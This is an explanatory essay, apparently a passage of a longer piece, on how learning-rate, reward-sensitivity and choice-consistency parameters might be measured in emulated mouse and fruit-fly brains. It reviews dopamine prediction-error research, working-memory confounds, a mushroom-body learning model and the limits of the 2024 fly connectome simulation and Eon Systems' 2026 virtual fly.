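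In the missing experiment, researchers would give mice the variable drops of water that Eshel and colleagues used, with and without a warning odour, and record the same dopamine neurons before and after several weeks of stress. A test with a cue learned before the stress could help show whether any change came from ρ or the gain.

### Does dopamine signal prediction errors at all?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, dispute the assumption made so far that dopamine signals a prediction error. They propose that animals learn mainly by looking backward. After an important event such as a reward, the animal searches its memory for events that preceded it more often than chance. In their account, dopamine marks an event as important enough to need an explanation.

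Jeong and colleagues' model differs in that the animal first learns a backward probability, how often a reward was preceded by a cue, and then converts it into a forward prediction of how often the cue will be followed by a reward. Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones, each followed by a drop of sugar, and also receives 100 drops without a tone. The forward probability is 100%, because sugar follows every tone, but the backward probability is only 50%, because a tone precedes half of the drops.

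The researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice and ran eleven tests for which the two theories made different predictions. In the simplest test, mice that had never done a laboratory task received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine responses grew with experience in every mouse. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the first drops should have caused the largest responses, because they were the most surprising. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the responses didn't seem to grow because the mice were slowly discovering that sugar was good.

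In another test, the mice first learned that a sound predicted sugar, and then the sugar stopped. The mice soon quit licking at the sound, but their dopamine response to it persisted long afterward. Under a simple prediction-error model, the response should disappear along with the licking. Under the backward-looking model, it should last, because the animal revises its belief about what precedes rewards only when it receives one. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) has since confirmed that repeating a cue without its reward suppresses the behaviour but does not erase the memory.

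If this theory is right, a weak dopamine response to sugar in an emulated mouse could just mean the mouse has had little experience of sugar. In the model, the response to random rewards settles after long experience at a level proportional to how much the animal wants them. A weak response at that stage could still indicate something like low reward sensitivity. But there would be no prediction-error gain to measure, and the tests for separating it from ρ would be meaningless.

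Defenders of the prediction-error account reply that Jeong and colleagues rejected only its simpler versions. A commentary in The Transmitter points out that temporal difference learning is a broad class of models, and that earlier work had already shown the simple ones to be inadequate. Jeong and colleagues agree that they can't rule out every version, because a modeller is free to choose how the animal divides time into situations. They regard this freedom as a weakness of the theory, which is fair, although a flexible theory can still be correct.

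*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which mice received extra rewards besides those that followed a cue. When the extra rewards were unannounced, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. In both cases the original cue preceded a smaller share of the rewards, so a purely backward-looking account has trouble explaining the difference. A temporal difference model can explain it if the animal also learns how much reward to expect between cues. Unannounced rewards raise that background expectation, so the cue adds less to it.

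Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, propose that dopamine sets how fast an animal changes its policy, its rule for what to do, while the error that drives learning comes from elsewhere. An animal can adjust its policy directly, or it can learn by estimating the value of each situation. The researchers tracked the face and body movements of untrained mice as they learned that a cue predicted a reward. Mice whose dopamine neurons responded differently to the first rewards went on to develop different behaviour, but these early responses did not predict how the value signal for the cue would develop. The results fitted a model in which dopamine plays the proposed role.

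On this view, a weak dopamine response in an emulation would mean slow learning from action. The mouse might like sugar as much as ever and eventually behave normally around it. The quantity an experimenter had labelled g would be closer to α. This would make little difference for predicting choices, but an experimenter who took the weak response as a sign of low ρ, and so of anhedonia, would be wrong.

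Mah, Golden and Constantinople, in *Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, tested in rats whether dopamine carries the learning rate as well as the prediction error. Animals learn faster when conditions change often, so if dopamine carried both, the same error should produce a larger response when the rat was learning quickly. It did not, which favours keeping g and α separate. The result also counts against the view that dopamine sets the learning rate, but their task differed from Coddington and colleagues' and involved trained rats, so the two findings may describe different stages of learning.

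Some dopamine signals may concern actions rather than rewards. Dopamine neurons also fire around the time of movements, and some researchers propose that certain cells encode an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and what it usually does in that situation. Such a signal would strengthen a habit each time the animal repeated an action, whether or not a reward followed. Weak responses in these cells would mean weak habits, which could matter for anhedonia because Bari and colleagues linked the two. An experimenter who recorded only the cells that respond to sugar would miss these weak responses.

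These roles could coexist in different neurons, or in the same neurons at different times. An experimenter could investigate them by halving the dopamine responses in an emulation of a healthy mouse. If the emulated mouse only learned more slowly, the responses would behave like a gain or a learning rate. If it also settled on lower expectations, they would affect value as well. The result would be informative only if the emulation's learning rules came from measurements of real synapses. If its builders had assumed that dopamine is a prediction error and programmed the synapses accordingly, the result would only reflect that assumption.

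## Why learning rate and choice consistency may have no single location in the brain

Because a learning model has one α and one β, researchers might look for one thing in the brain that corresponds to each. In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four chemicals, which small groups of cells release across much of the brain, each handle one quantity in a learning model. In his proposal, dopamine carries the prediction error, acetylcholine sets the learning rate, noradrenaline sets the inverse temperature, and serotonin sets how heavily an animal discounts rewards that are far in the future.

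The reasoning appears in an early abstract from ATR, a Japanese research institute where Doya worked. Most learning robots worked only in laboratories, yet even primitive animals adjust to unfamiliar surroundings without a supervisor. The brain must therefore have a way to tune its own learning, and chemicals that reach nearly every region at once are good candidates. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from an online textbook, presents the proposal as an extension of the discovery that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. If Doya was right, an experimenter could find an emulation's learning rate by logging its simulated acetylcholine.

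The proposal's one-to-one assignments have not held up well in the many experiments it inspired. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), 100 people had a brain scan that measured how fast they made dopamine, then did a learning task on three occasions after taking a placebo, sulpiride or methylphenidate. People who made dopamine faster relied more on working memory, the short-term store that holds a few items in mind. Sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, reduced this reliance. Methylphenidate, which slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline, seemed to speed up a more gradual kind of learning in people who made dopamine quickly, although this result did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. Dopamine therefore affects how much people use working memory, and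 perhaps also the learning rate that Doya assigned to acetylcholine.

The term "learning rate" also has two meanings. The forum post *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)*, which defends Doya's view of acetylcholine, defines the learning rate as a multiplier on changes to synapses. The fitted α measures how far an expectation moves after a surprise, which can happen for reasons other than a change in synapses.

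### Memory that looks like learning

Collins and Frank (2012), in *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?*, designed a task to separate gradual learning from working memory. Players see one picture at a time and find out by trial and error which of three keys goes with it. The feedback is always truthful. Each block has its own set of two to six pictures, shown in mixed order until the player has seen each one at least ten times.

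People learn two pictures almost at once and six much more slowly. If they learned only by gradual updating, the number of other pictures should not affect how fast they learned each one. People also make more mistakes when more trials have passed since they last saw a picture. Collins and Frank could not reproduce this behaviour with a model that learned only by gradual updating, even when they gave it a separate learning system for each number of pictures.

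Their own model combines a gradual learner with a working memory that has a learning rate of 1 but holds only a few pictures and soon forgets them. Suppose a player can hold three pictures and relies on memory 90% of the time for the pictures it holds. With two pictures in the block, memory has a weight of 0.9. With six, it holds only half of them, so its average weight is 0.45. Let the gradual learner have a rate of 0.05. After one correct answer, the memory's estimate of that key's value is 1 and the gradual learner's is 0.05, so the weighted averages are

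two pictures: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.91

six pictures: 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.48.

A researcher who fitted a single learning rate to this first step would get 0.91 in one block and 0.48 in the other. For a player who can hold only two pictures, the figure with six pictures falls to 0.34. That player looks like a slow learner, but the gradual process is the same in both people. (The real model averages choice probabilities instead of values, which has a similar effect.)

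Collins and Frank also found that COMT, a gene that mainly affects the prefrontal cortex, influenced memory capacity in the model but not the learning rate. GPR6, a gene that has more effect in the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that include the striatum), influenced the learning rate. A single fitted learning rate, α, would mix the contributions of both systems.

Memory also changes the brain's error signals. Collins, Ciullo and colleagues (2017), in *Working Memory Load Strengthens Reward Prediction Errors*, scanned people during the task and found weaker prediction-error signals in the striatum when there were few enough pictures to hold in mind. An experimenter who gave an emulation an easy task might measure a low prediction-error gain in a healthy brain. The problem probably extends to emulated mice, since *Adolescent and adult mice use both incremental reinforcement learning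 and short term memory* reports that real mice combine the two processes.

Even the gradual part may not be learning from reward. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people. Each picture has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from failure should avoid the wrong key they have pressed more often. People did this when there were few pictures, but mostly did not when there were six. The best model combined working memory with a habit that grew stronger each time the person pressed a key for a picture, whether the answer was right or wrong.

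Such a habit would never find the right key by itself, but memory steers the person toward that key early on, and repetition then strengthens the habit of pressing it. When Collins simulated the combination, the habit came to closely resemble a learned value. The habit process has a rate of change but no reward value and no prediction error, so it contains no ρ or g for an experimenter to measure. Collins does not rule out gradual reward learning. A model with all three processes also reproduced the pattern of errors, although it fitted worse overall, and reward learning may matter more in other tasks.

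*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reached a similar result for a game with four options that pay varying numbers of points. A computer search produced programs that predict people's choices, and the best one seemed to update the value of the chosen option gradually. When the researchers simplified it, they found it could just replace the old value with the latest reward.

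These results make it harder to interpret the low learning rates that some studies have found in depressed people, but they don't show that poor memory is the cause. *Model-Based Electroencephalography Phenotyping Uncovers Distinct Neurocomputational Mechanisms Underlying Learning Impairments Across Psychopathologies* used scalp recordings to track both processes during the picture task. People with depression did not differ reliably from healthy people on either, but people with bipolar disorder differed on both.

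The picture task doesn't separate the processes perfectly, either. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (Bera, Fengler and colleagues, 2026) found that models fitted only to choices overestimated the gradual learning rate. In a surprise test after many intervening blocks, when working memory could no longer help, people did worse than those models predicted. Models that also used reaction times predicted the test results accurately. These models also detected slower gradual learning in people with schizophrenia, which the choice-only models did not detect.

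### Learning while the connections stay fixed

An animal can also learn without changing any synapses. With ρ = 1, the basic update can be rearranged as

Q + α(r − Q) = (1 − α)Q + αr.

A simulated cell that feeds 80% of its activity back to itself and receives 20% of a reward signal follows this equation exactly, with α = 0.2. Its activity rises after rewards and falls when they stop, as an expectation with that learning rate would, but the strengths of both connections stay the same. An experimenter who measured how much the synapses changed after each surprise would get zero. The learning rate depends on the two fixed connection strengths. In a brain, where a single cell can't sustain its activity for long, the learning rate would depend on the wiring of a whole network.

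Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, showed how such a network could arise. In their model, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of a simulated prefrontal cortex as it practises many related tasks, until the network develops a second learning algorithm that runs entirely in its activity and learns each new task much faster. The network therefore has two learning rates. The first is how quickly dopamine changes the connections over long training, which an experimenter would measure by examining the synapses. The second is how quickly the network's choices adapt during a single task, which researchers would estimate by fitting a model to those choices.

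Experiments on mice support this division. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* compared mice with artificial networks whose connections stayed fixed for 500 trials at a time, so the networks could learn within a session only through their activity. When the researchers blocked synaptic change in the mice's orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the mice no longer improved their strategy from day to day, but trained mice could still adjust their choices from trial to trial.

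Behaviour alone often can't show which mechanism produced it. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* presents two models of how animals might solve a task in which the better option changes without warning. Both models receive the same recorded brain activity, but one uses fast synaptic change and the other has frozen connections. In an emulation, an experimenter could test these explanations directly by restoring a trained mouse from a saved state, freezing all its synapses, and switching the sugar to the other spout. If the mouse still changed its preference at the usual speed, its learning rate in that task would be a property of its network activity.

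### When a low learning rate is correct

The right learning rate depends on how often reward chances change. If a spout's chance of giving sugar never changes, the best estimate is the average result of all visits so far, and the 50th visit should move the estimate by only 1/50 of the error. If the chance keeps changing, old results become misleading and recent ones should count for more.

A standard result from statistics, the Kalman filter, gives the best rate when a value drifts at random. Let q be the variance of the drift between visits divided by the variance of the noise in each reward. In the long run, the best α solves

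α² + qα − q = 0.

The best learning rate is about 0.10 when q is 0.01, 0.27 when q is 0.1, and 0.62 when q is 1. A mouse with a learning rate of 0.10 may therefore have nothing wrong with it if its surroundings hardly change, as in most laboratory cages.

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues showed in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007) that people give recent outcomes more weight when the chances of reward are changing. Volunteers chose between two options whose chances of reward were constant in one phase and changed repeatedly in another. A model that estimated how changeable the rewards were, with no learning rate fitted to each person, predicted their choices better than ordinary learning models with one or two fitted rates per person.

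Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, reflected the estimate of changeability, and people with a stronger signal there tended to have higher learning rates. This region is unlikely to set the rate alone. *Functionally Dissociable Influences on Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* found three separate influences on how much people revised a prediction. Surprise was associated with activity in the visual cortex, and uncertainty with activity in prefrontal and parietal areas. People also revised more after a larger reward, even though its size was irrelevant to the prediction.

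Drugs can also change how people adjust their learning rate to their surroundings. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, 102 people learned in stable and changeable conditions after taking methylphenidate or a placebo. Methylphenidate increased the difference between their learning rates in the two conditions. A single measurement of α would not show this effect, because the drug changed how the rate responded to the conditions.

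A low learning rate in an emulated mouse could therefore mean that the mouse correctly judges its world to be stable, that it wrongly judges a changing world to be stable, or that it notices the changes but fails to adjust. The experimenter could start the same saved mouse in a stable task and in a changeable one. A healthy mouse should come to learn faster in the changeable task. If the emulated mouse doesn't, the experimenter could look for brain activity that tracks how often the rewards change. Finding such activity would suggest that the mouse notices the changes but doesn't adjust to them.

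### Many ways to choose inconsistently

Inverse temperature is just as hard to locate. Suppose a mouse values the left spout one unit more than the right and has a β of 3, so it goes left 95% of the time. If it then loses attention and chooses at random on 27% of trials, about the rate Bera and colleagues estimated for healthy people, it will go left on 0.73 × 95% + 0.27 × 50%, or about 83% of trials. Fitting a model with no lapse term would give a β of about 1.6, even though the mouse compares the two values as well as before.

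Large differences in value can reveal lapses. As one spout becomes much better than the other, a mouse with a low β will eventually choose it almost every time, but a mouse with lapses will still choose the worse spout about one time in seven.

An animal may also try the worse option on purpose, in case it has improved. This exploration can be sensible, but it lowers the fitted β. It should be more common for options the animal hasn't tried lately, and it has no value on the last trial, because the animal can't use what it learns in a later choice. Low reward sensitivity (ρ) also looks like a low β, because choices usually reveal only the product ρβ.

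Caution has the opposite effect. Bera and colleagues found that healthy people waited for more evidence before answering when they had more pictures to remember, which made them slower but more accurate. People with schizophrenia adjusted less. Someone's choices can therefore become less consistent because they decide sooner, with no change in how they value the options or in how noisy their neurons are.

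In an emulation, the experimenter could separate these causes by saving the mouse's state just before a choice and running that moment a thousand times, with different random noise in the simulated neurons each time. If the mouse went left about half the time, the noise would explain its inconsistency. If it went left every time, that choice was not random, and the learning model must be missing the reason for it.

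### What complete access to a microprocessor revealed

Researchers can inspect every part of a system and still describe it incorrectly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They used an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors, which let them record or remove any transistor. Engineers already know how the chip works, so the researchers could check what the methods found. They treated the start-up of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

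They first removed one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases this had no effect, and in 1,560 all three games failed to start. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed. These transistors carry out basic operations, such as part of an addition, that only that game happened to require. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the result that the chip contains a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

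The activity of a few transistors was closely related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, but none of the five the researchers highlight controls brightness directly. In a brain, a similar relationship could persuade an experimenter that a cell represents the value of sugar. The researchers also summarised the whole chip's activity with six patterns. Some matched real signals, including the clock that synchronises the chip, but finding them explained little about how the chip processes information.

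Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a microprocessor, and their methods were fairly simple. They think experiments that isolate one operation, such as repeated addition, would have been more informative. An experimenter measuring a learning rate has an advantage here because the learning model specifies what that quantity should do. Jonas and Kording say that a correct hypothesis about a system's structure would be reasonably easy to test, but the experimenter could start with a wrong one and find something that roughly fits it.

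### Testing a candidate variable

Suppose an experimenter finds a group of simulated cells whose activity seems to correspond to α. The first test is whether that activity predicts the fitted learning rate in data not used to find the cells, such as data from other runs or other mice. The brightness transistors show why passing this test isn't enough.

Next, the experimenter would change the activity and see whether behaviour changes as the model predicts. In the earlier example, where a spout gives a reward on 75% of visits, doubling α from 0.05 to 0.10 should raise the average expectation after ten visits from 0.30 to 0.49. After 100 visits it should make almost no difference, because the expectation ends up near 0.75 in both cases. If the change also raised the final level, the activity would be affecting value as well as learning speed. If it made the mouse thirsty or clumsy, a faster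 rise in sugar drinking would be weak evidence that α had changed. Removing the cells would be a poor test, because the mouse might fail to learn for another reason, such as being unable to see the spouts.

The last test is whether the relationship holds in new tasks. The *Donkey Kong* transistor fails this test because its apparent role depends on which games the researchers chose. Learning rates may fail it too, since the same person's fitted rates often differ between tasks. Some cells might control how fast a mouse learns about spouts but not how fast it learns a maze. They would still be worth measuring, but the experimenter should call the result a learning rate for spouts.

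A variable can pass all three tests without having a single location. The temperature of a gas is a real quantity that no single molecule has, and a learning rate could likewise depend on thousands of connections. An experimenter would then have to calculate the learning rate from all of those connections, and change them together to test it.

### Finding a better description than a fixed rate

If no variable passes, the model itself may be wrong. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) describes a way to find a better model from behaviour. The researchers trained very small artificial networks to predict the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people in six reward-learning tasks. For the animals, networks with one to four units were enough. The small networks predicted choices better than every standard model tested,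 including more than 30 for the animal tasks, although some of the improvements were small.

Networks this small are simple enough to understand. With one unit, the researchers can plot how much each outcome changes an animal's preference for one option against the current strength of that preference. In the basic learning model, the points for each outcome fall on a straight line, because the prediction error shrinks steadily as the expectation approaches the reward. One monkey's lines were curved, so its learning rate depended on its current preference. A single fitted α would be an average over these rates, and it would change if the task kept the monkey at stronger or weaker preferences.

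A two-unit network revealed another departure from the standard learning model. When a monkey chose an option and got no reward, the value of that option moved toward the value of the other option rather than toward zero. With this rule added, the standard model predicted choices almost as well as the network did. A researcher using the model without the rule would have had to explain the same behaviour by adjusting α or β.

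The method needs a lot of data because even a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable numbers, compared with two to ten in most standard models. Each animal had to complete 500 to 3,000 trials before its network did better than the standard models. Training a large network on all the animals, then training a tiny one to imitate it for each individual, reduced this to 350 trials in one task. People usually did only 150 to 200 trials, and their choices needed larger networks, with 5 to 20 units. An emulation could supply as many trials as the method needs.

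The units in these networks describe behaviour and need not correspond to anything in the brain. An experimenter would still have to look for matching activity in the emulation and run the same three tests on it, but the search would start from a description that fits the animal's choices.

Ji-An and colleagues also applied their analysis to an artificial agent that learns through its activity, much like the one Wang and colleagues built. Researchers had previously interpreted the agent's choices and error signals as evidence that it planned ahead using a model of the task. Ji-An and colleagues found that its behaviour was closer to Bayesian inference, in which it keeps updating the probability that each option is currently the better one. Researchers had complete access to the agent's internal state from the start, and the agent is far simpler than a mouse.

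## How a reading would be taken from an emulation, and what present emulations lack

The fruit fly is the easiest animal for working out how to take these readings, because researchers have mapped the wiring of its whole brain and know where it stores memories of smells. It stores them in the mushroom body, where neurons carrying odour signals meet dopamine neurons. No existing fly emulation could supply all the readings, but a small published model of the mushroom body shows what they would involve.

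### How a fly learns about a smell

Kenyon cells carry odour signals in the fly's mushroom body, and each odour activates about 5–10% of them. These cells connect to output neurons, some of which steer the fly toward an odour and some away from it. Two groups of dopamine neurons adjust these connections. Most neurons in the PAM group respond to rewards, while the PPL1 group responds to punishments.

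If a fly smells banana while it tastes sugar, the sugar activates the PAM neurons, and their dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to the avoidance neurons. The next time the fly smells banana, its avoidance neurons fire less, so it is more likely to approach. An electric shock instead activates the PPL1 neurons, and their dopamine weakens the synapses to the approach neurons.

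Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), in *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, built a learning model based on this circuit. In their model, the fly's expectation (Q) is the firing rate of its approach neurons minus that of its avoidance neurons. The circuit subtracts this expectation from reward through the avoidance neurons, which also excite the reward dopamine neurons. As the fly learns to expect sugar, the avoidance neurons fire less, so the dopamine neurons receive less input and respond less to the same drop of sugar.

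In the simpler of their two main versions, each pairing of an odour with an outcome changes a synapse by

η × k × (λ − d),

where k is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, d is the dopamine neuron's firing rate, and λ is the dopamine rate at which the synapse stays the same. The researchers call η the learning rate, but it describes a single synapse and differs from the α that a fit to behaviour would give.

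### Taking the readings

Suppose an emulated fly works exactly like this model, but the experimenter doesn't know its settings. The smell of banana activates ten Kenyon cells, each firing once per second. The fly has often smelled banana but never with sugar, so its approach and avoidance neurons both respond at 2.5 spikes per second, and Q is 0.

To measure reward sensitivity (ρ), the experimenter gives unexpected sugar at several strengths and records the reward dopamine neurons. These neurons might fire two extra spikes per second for a standard drop and one extra for a drop half as sweet. As in mammals, the slope of this response against sweetness is the product of ρ and the prediction-error gain (g), so the experimenter has to find g separately.

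To find g, the experimenter holds the sugar constant and varies the expectation, Q. She pairs banana with a standard drop several times, measuring Q from the output neurons before each pairing. Q rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.875 and 1.16, while the response to the drop falls from 2 spikes per second to 1.5, 1.125 and 0.84. Each unit of expectation lowers the response by one spike per second, so g is 1. Dividing the first slope by g gives a ρ of 2, the level at which the fly's expectation of a standard drop will settle.

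Value is now measured in units of the output neurons' firing rate, but as with the mouse, it is safest to compare values only within one brain.

To find the learning rate, the experimenter measures the synapses. On the first pairing, dopamine firing rises by 2 and each of the ten synapses weakens by 0.05, so η is 0.025. Together the ten changes move the expectation by 0.5, a quarter of the prediction error, so α is 0.25. If banana activated twenty Kenyon cells and nothing else differed, α would be 0.5 even though η was the same. An experimenter who examined only single synapses could therefore miss a difference in how fast two flies learn. In some simulations, Bennett and colleagues held total Kenyon cell firing constant so that α would not depend on the number of active cells.

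Measuring choice consistency (β) takes repeated choices. After long training, the experimenter saves the fly's state, offers it banana and an odour with a Q of 0, and runs the choice a thousand times from that state with fresh noise in the neurons. If banana has a Q of 2 and the fly picks it 88% of the time, β is ln(0.88/0.12)/2, or about 1.

Researchers usually test real flies in groups, counting how many walk toward each end of a tube. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left, that last for days. A group test mixes these habits with randomness, but repeated runs of one emulated fly would not.

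Finally, the experimenter alters one quantity at a time and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. The table gives the model's predictions of how often the fly will choose banana.

| Change to the emulated fly | After 5 pairings | After 50 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 88% |
| Half the synaptic change per unit of dopamine | 73% | 88% |
| Half the response to sugar | 68% | 73% |
| Half the choice consistency | 68% | 73% |

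As with the mouse, a change in learning rate alone should affect only the early choices. The experimenter could distinguish a weaker response to sugar from noisier choice only by measuring the dopamine response to an unexpected drop.

The circuit also limits how high expectation can rise, because it stops rising once the avoidance neurons fall silent, here at 2.5. Drops worth 3 and 4 would both reach an expectation of 2.5, so the fly would choose between them at random. Someone who looked only at its choices could be misled into thinking it was indifferent to the difference, but its dopamine neurons would still respond more to the larger drop. Bennett and colleagues remove the limit in their second version by adding connections, some of which researchers have found in fly larvae but not confirmed in adults.

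### Do fly dopamine neurons signal prediction errors?

The procedure assumes that a fly's dopamine neurons respond less to sugar when the fly expects it, as they would if they signaled prediction errors. Researchers have more often interpreted the activity of these neurons as a signal of the reward or punishment itself, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for prediction errors in flies is indirect.

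One objection comes from experiments on blocking. Researchers first teach an insect that odour X brings sugar, then present X and a second odour, Y, together with sugar. X already predicts the sugar, so an insect that learns from prediction errors should learn nothing about Y. In many experiments, insects learn about Y anyway.

Bennett and colleagues reply that Kenyon cells respond to a mixture differently from how they respond to each odour alone. The mixture activates only some of the synapses that store the memory of X, so the sugar is still partly surprising. In their simulations, this effect can weaken or abolish blocking. The effect should be smaller when the two cues come from different senses, and locusts do show strong blocking in that case. The reply is convincing, but it also means weak blocking in flies can't settle the question.

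Recordings have been ambiguous too. Dylla and colleagues found that dopamine responses shrank over repeated pairings of an odour with an outcome, as they should if the neurons signal prediction errors. But the responses shrank about as much when 90 seconds separated the odour from the outcome, so the researchers concluded that the neurons do not signal errors. The neurons' response to the odour also grew after training, which contradicts Bennett and colleagues' model, although temporal difference learning can explain it.

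The best support comes from experiments by Felsenberg and colleagues, who taught flies to expect a reward after an odour and then presented the odour alone. Flies normally lose their preference for the odour after this, but they kept it when the researchers blocked the punishment dopamine neurons during the unrewarded odour. A missing reward therefore seems to act through the same neurons as a punishment, which makes sense if those neurons respond to outcomes worse than expected.

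Bennett and colleagues also compared their two versions with 439 behavioural experiments from 14 studies. Many of these experiments switched particular neurons on or off. The correlations between simulated and real effects were 0.68 and 0.65, so each version accounts for a little under half of the variation. Both versions learn from prediction errors, so the comparison doesn't show that a model without them would do worse.

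*Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila* (Zhao, Widmer and colleagues, 2021) reports conditioning experiments that simple association between odour and shock does not explain well. It offers two explanations: dopamine neurons might carry the prediction error, or they might carry the target, which is the value that the output neurons should learn to predict. If they carry the target, their response to sugar would stay the same however strongly the fly expected it. The experimenter's second measurement would then give a gain of zero, and the error would have to arise elsewhere, probably at the synapses onto the output neurons.

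More detailed simulations have not settled the matter. The models in *Prediction error drives associative learning and conditioned behavior* (Jürgensen, Sakagiannis and colleagues, 2024) and *A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* both produce prediction errors through feedback from output neurons to dopamine neurons. They show that the wiring could compute errors, but not that it does. *Beyond prediction error* (Webb, 2024) reviews 25 years of such models and calls the mushroom body's actual learning rule an open question.

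### What would change for a mouse or a human

The steps would be the same in a mouse, where the experimenter would record dopamine neurons in the midbrain and measure synapses in the striatum. But the mouse's anatomy makes it harder to tell which synapses a given dopamine neuron can change. Researchers know this roughly for the mushroom body, because each of its compartments has its own dopamine neurons and output neurons. A mouse also has working memory and networks that learn through their activity, so its synapses would account for only part of the learning rate estimated from its choices.

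Researchers have mapped far less of the mouse brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece mapped in detail by September 2025 was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. That piece contains none of the midbrain's dopamine neurons. Projects under way at the time aimed to map 2–3% of the brain. The largest human piece was also about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

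A wiring map is also less informative for a mammal than for a fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains are wired similarly from one fly to the next, and that learning shapes function more in the mammalian cortex. What a particular mouse expects from sugar probably depends heavily on the strengths of its synapses. Electron microscopy shows where synapses are but reveals little about the molecules that determine their strength. An emulation built from such a map might therefore reproduce a mouse's anatomy but not its expectations.

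Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain with simplified neurons would need one to two terabytes of memory, about four to seven times what a leading graphics processor held in 2025. One such processor could still do the calculations fast enough.

### What the 2024 fly model leaves out

Flies have the most complete brain models of any animal with a brain of similar size. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from the brain of an adult female fly. In the model, every neuron has the same electrical properties. The number of synapses between two neurons determines the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers tuned a single constant that scales all the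 connections.

Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that despite its simplicity, the model matched experimental results in 91% of 164 tests, mostly about feeding and grooming. Wiring alone evidently explains a good deal about these behaviours.

The model explains much less about reward learning. Its dopamine neurons excite the cells they connect to, but dopamine does not change any synapse. An experimenter could deliver sugar and record the dopamine neurons, but the synaptic learning rate would be zero. Neurons are also silent unless something stimulates them. A dopamine neuron that starts at zero can't fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive, so the experimenter could not measure its response to the missing reward.

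Even the response to sugar would be hard to interpret. Shiu and colleagues tuned their single constant so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. Changing the constant would also change the dopamine response, so the size of that response would partly reflect the researchers' choice. The model might still show which dopamine neurons respond most to sugar, because that pattern depends partly on the wiring.

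The model has no hunger either, so it can't represent the difference between a starved fly and a fed one. More importantly for anhedonia, it can't retain the effects of stress. Once the activity dies away, the simulated fly is the same as it was before, so its response to sugar would be no different after a month of simulated shocks than on the first day.

### The claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and starts to eat. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Neuroscientists objected, and the company's technical account supports much of their criticism.

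Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined member Shiu's brain model to existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and reads the activity of a few neurons that normally send commands to the body. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, turn that activity into walking or grooming. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. The visual system's activity has little influence on what the fly does.

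The objection is that the controllers can already produce walking and grooming. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk could have produced a similar video. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, so the word "upload" adds little.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues made a similar point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They took a network based on the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* and trained a second network to convert its activity into movements of a virtual fly. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. A virtual fly's eager drinking of sugar may likewise reflect the trained body more than the value of sugar to the brain.

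The brain model's omissions are the more important problem for reading reward parameters. Eon Systems says that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing", and gives hunger, satiety and arousal as examples of states that change how real flies respond. Shiu's model lacked synaptic changes and modulation by dopamine, and the virtual body did not add either.

Other researchers are improving the connection between brain and body. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a model from the Janelia research campus that links a fly's wiring to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of touch-sensitive bristles. Activating certain neurons makes the virtual fly turn as it walks. A better body would make tests of behaviour more believable, but it would not supply the missing learning rules.

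### The male fly map and the games that followed

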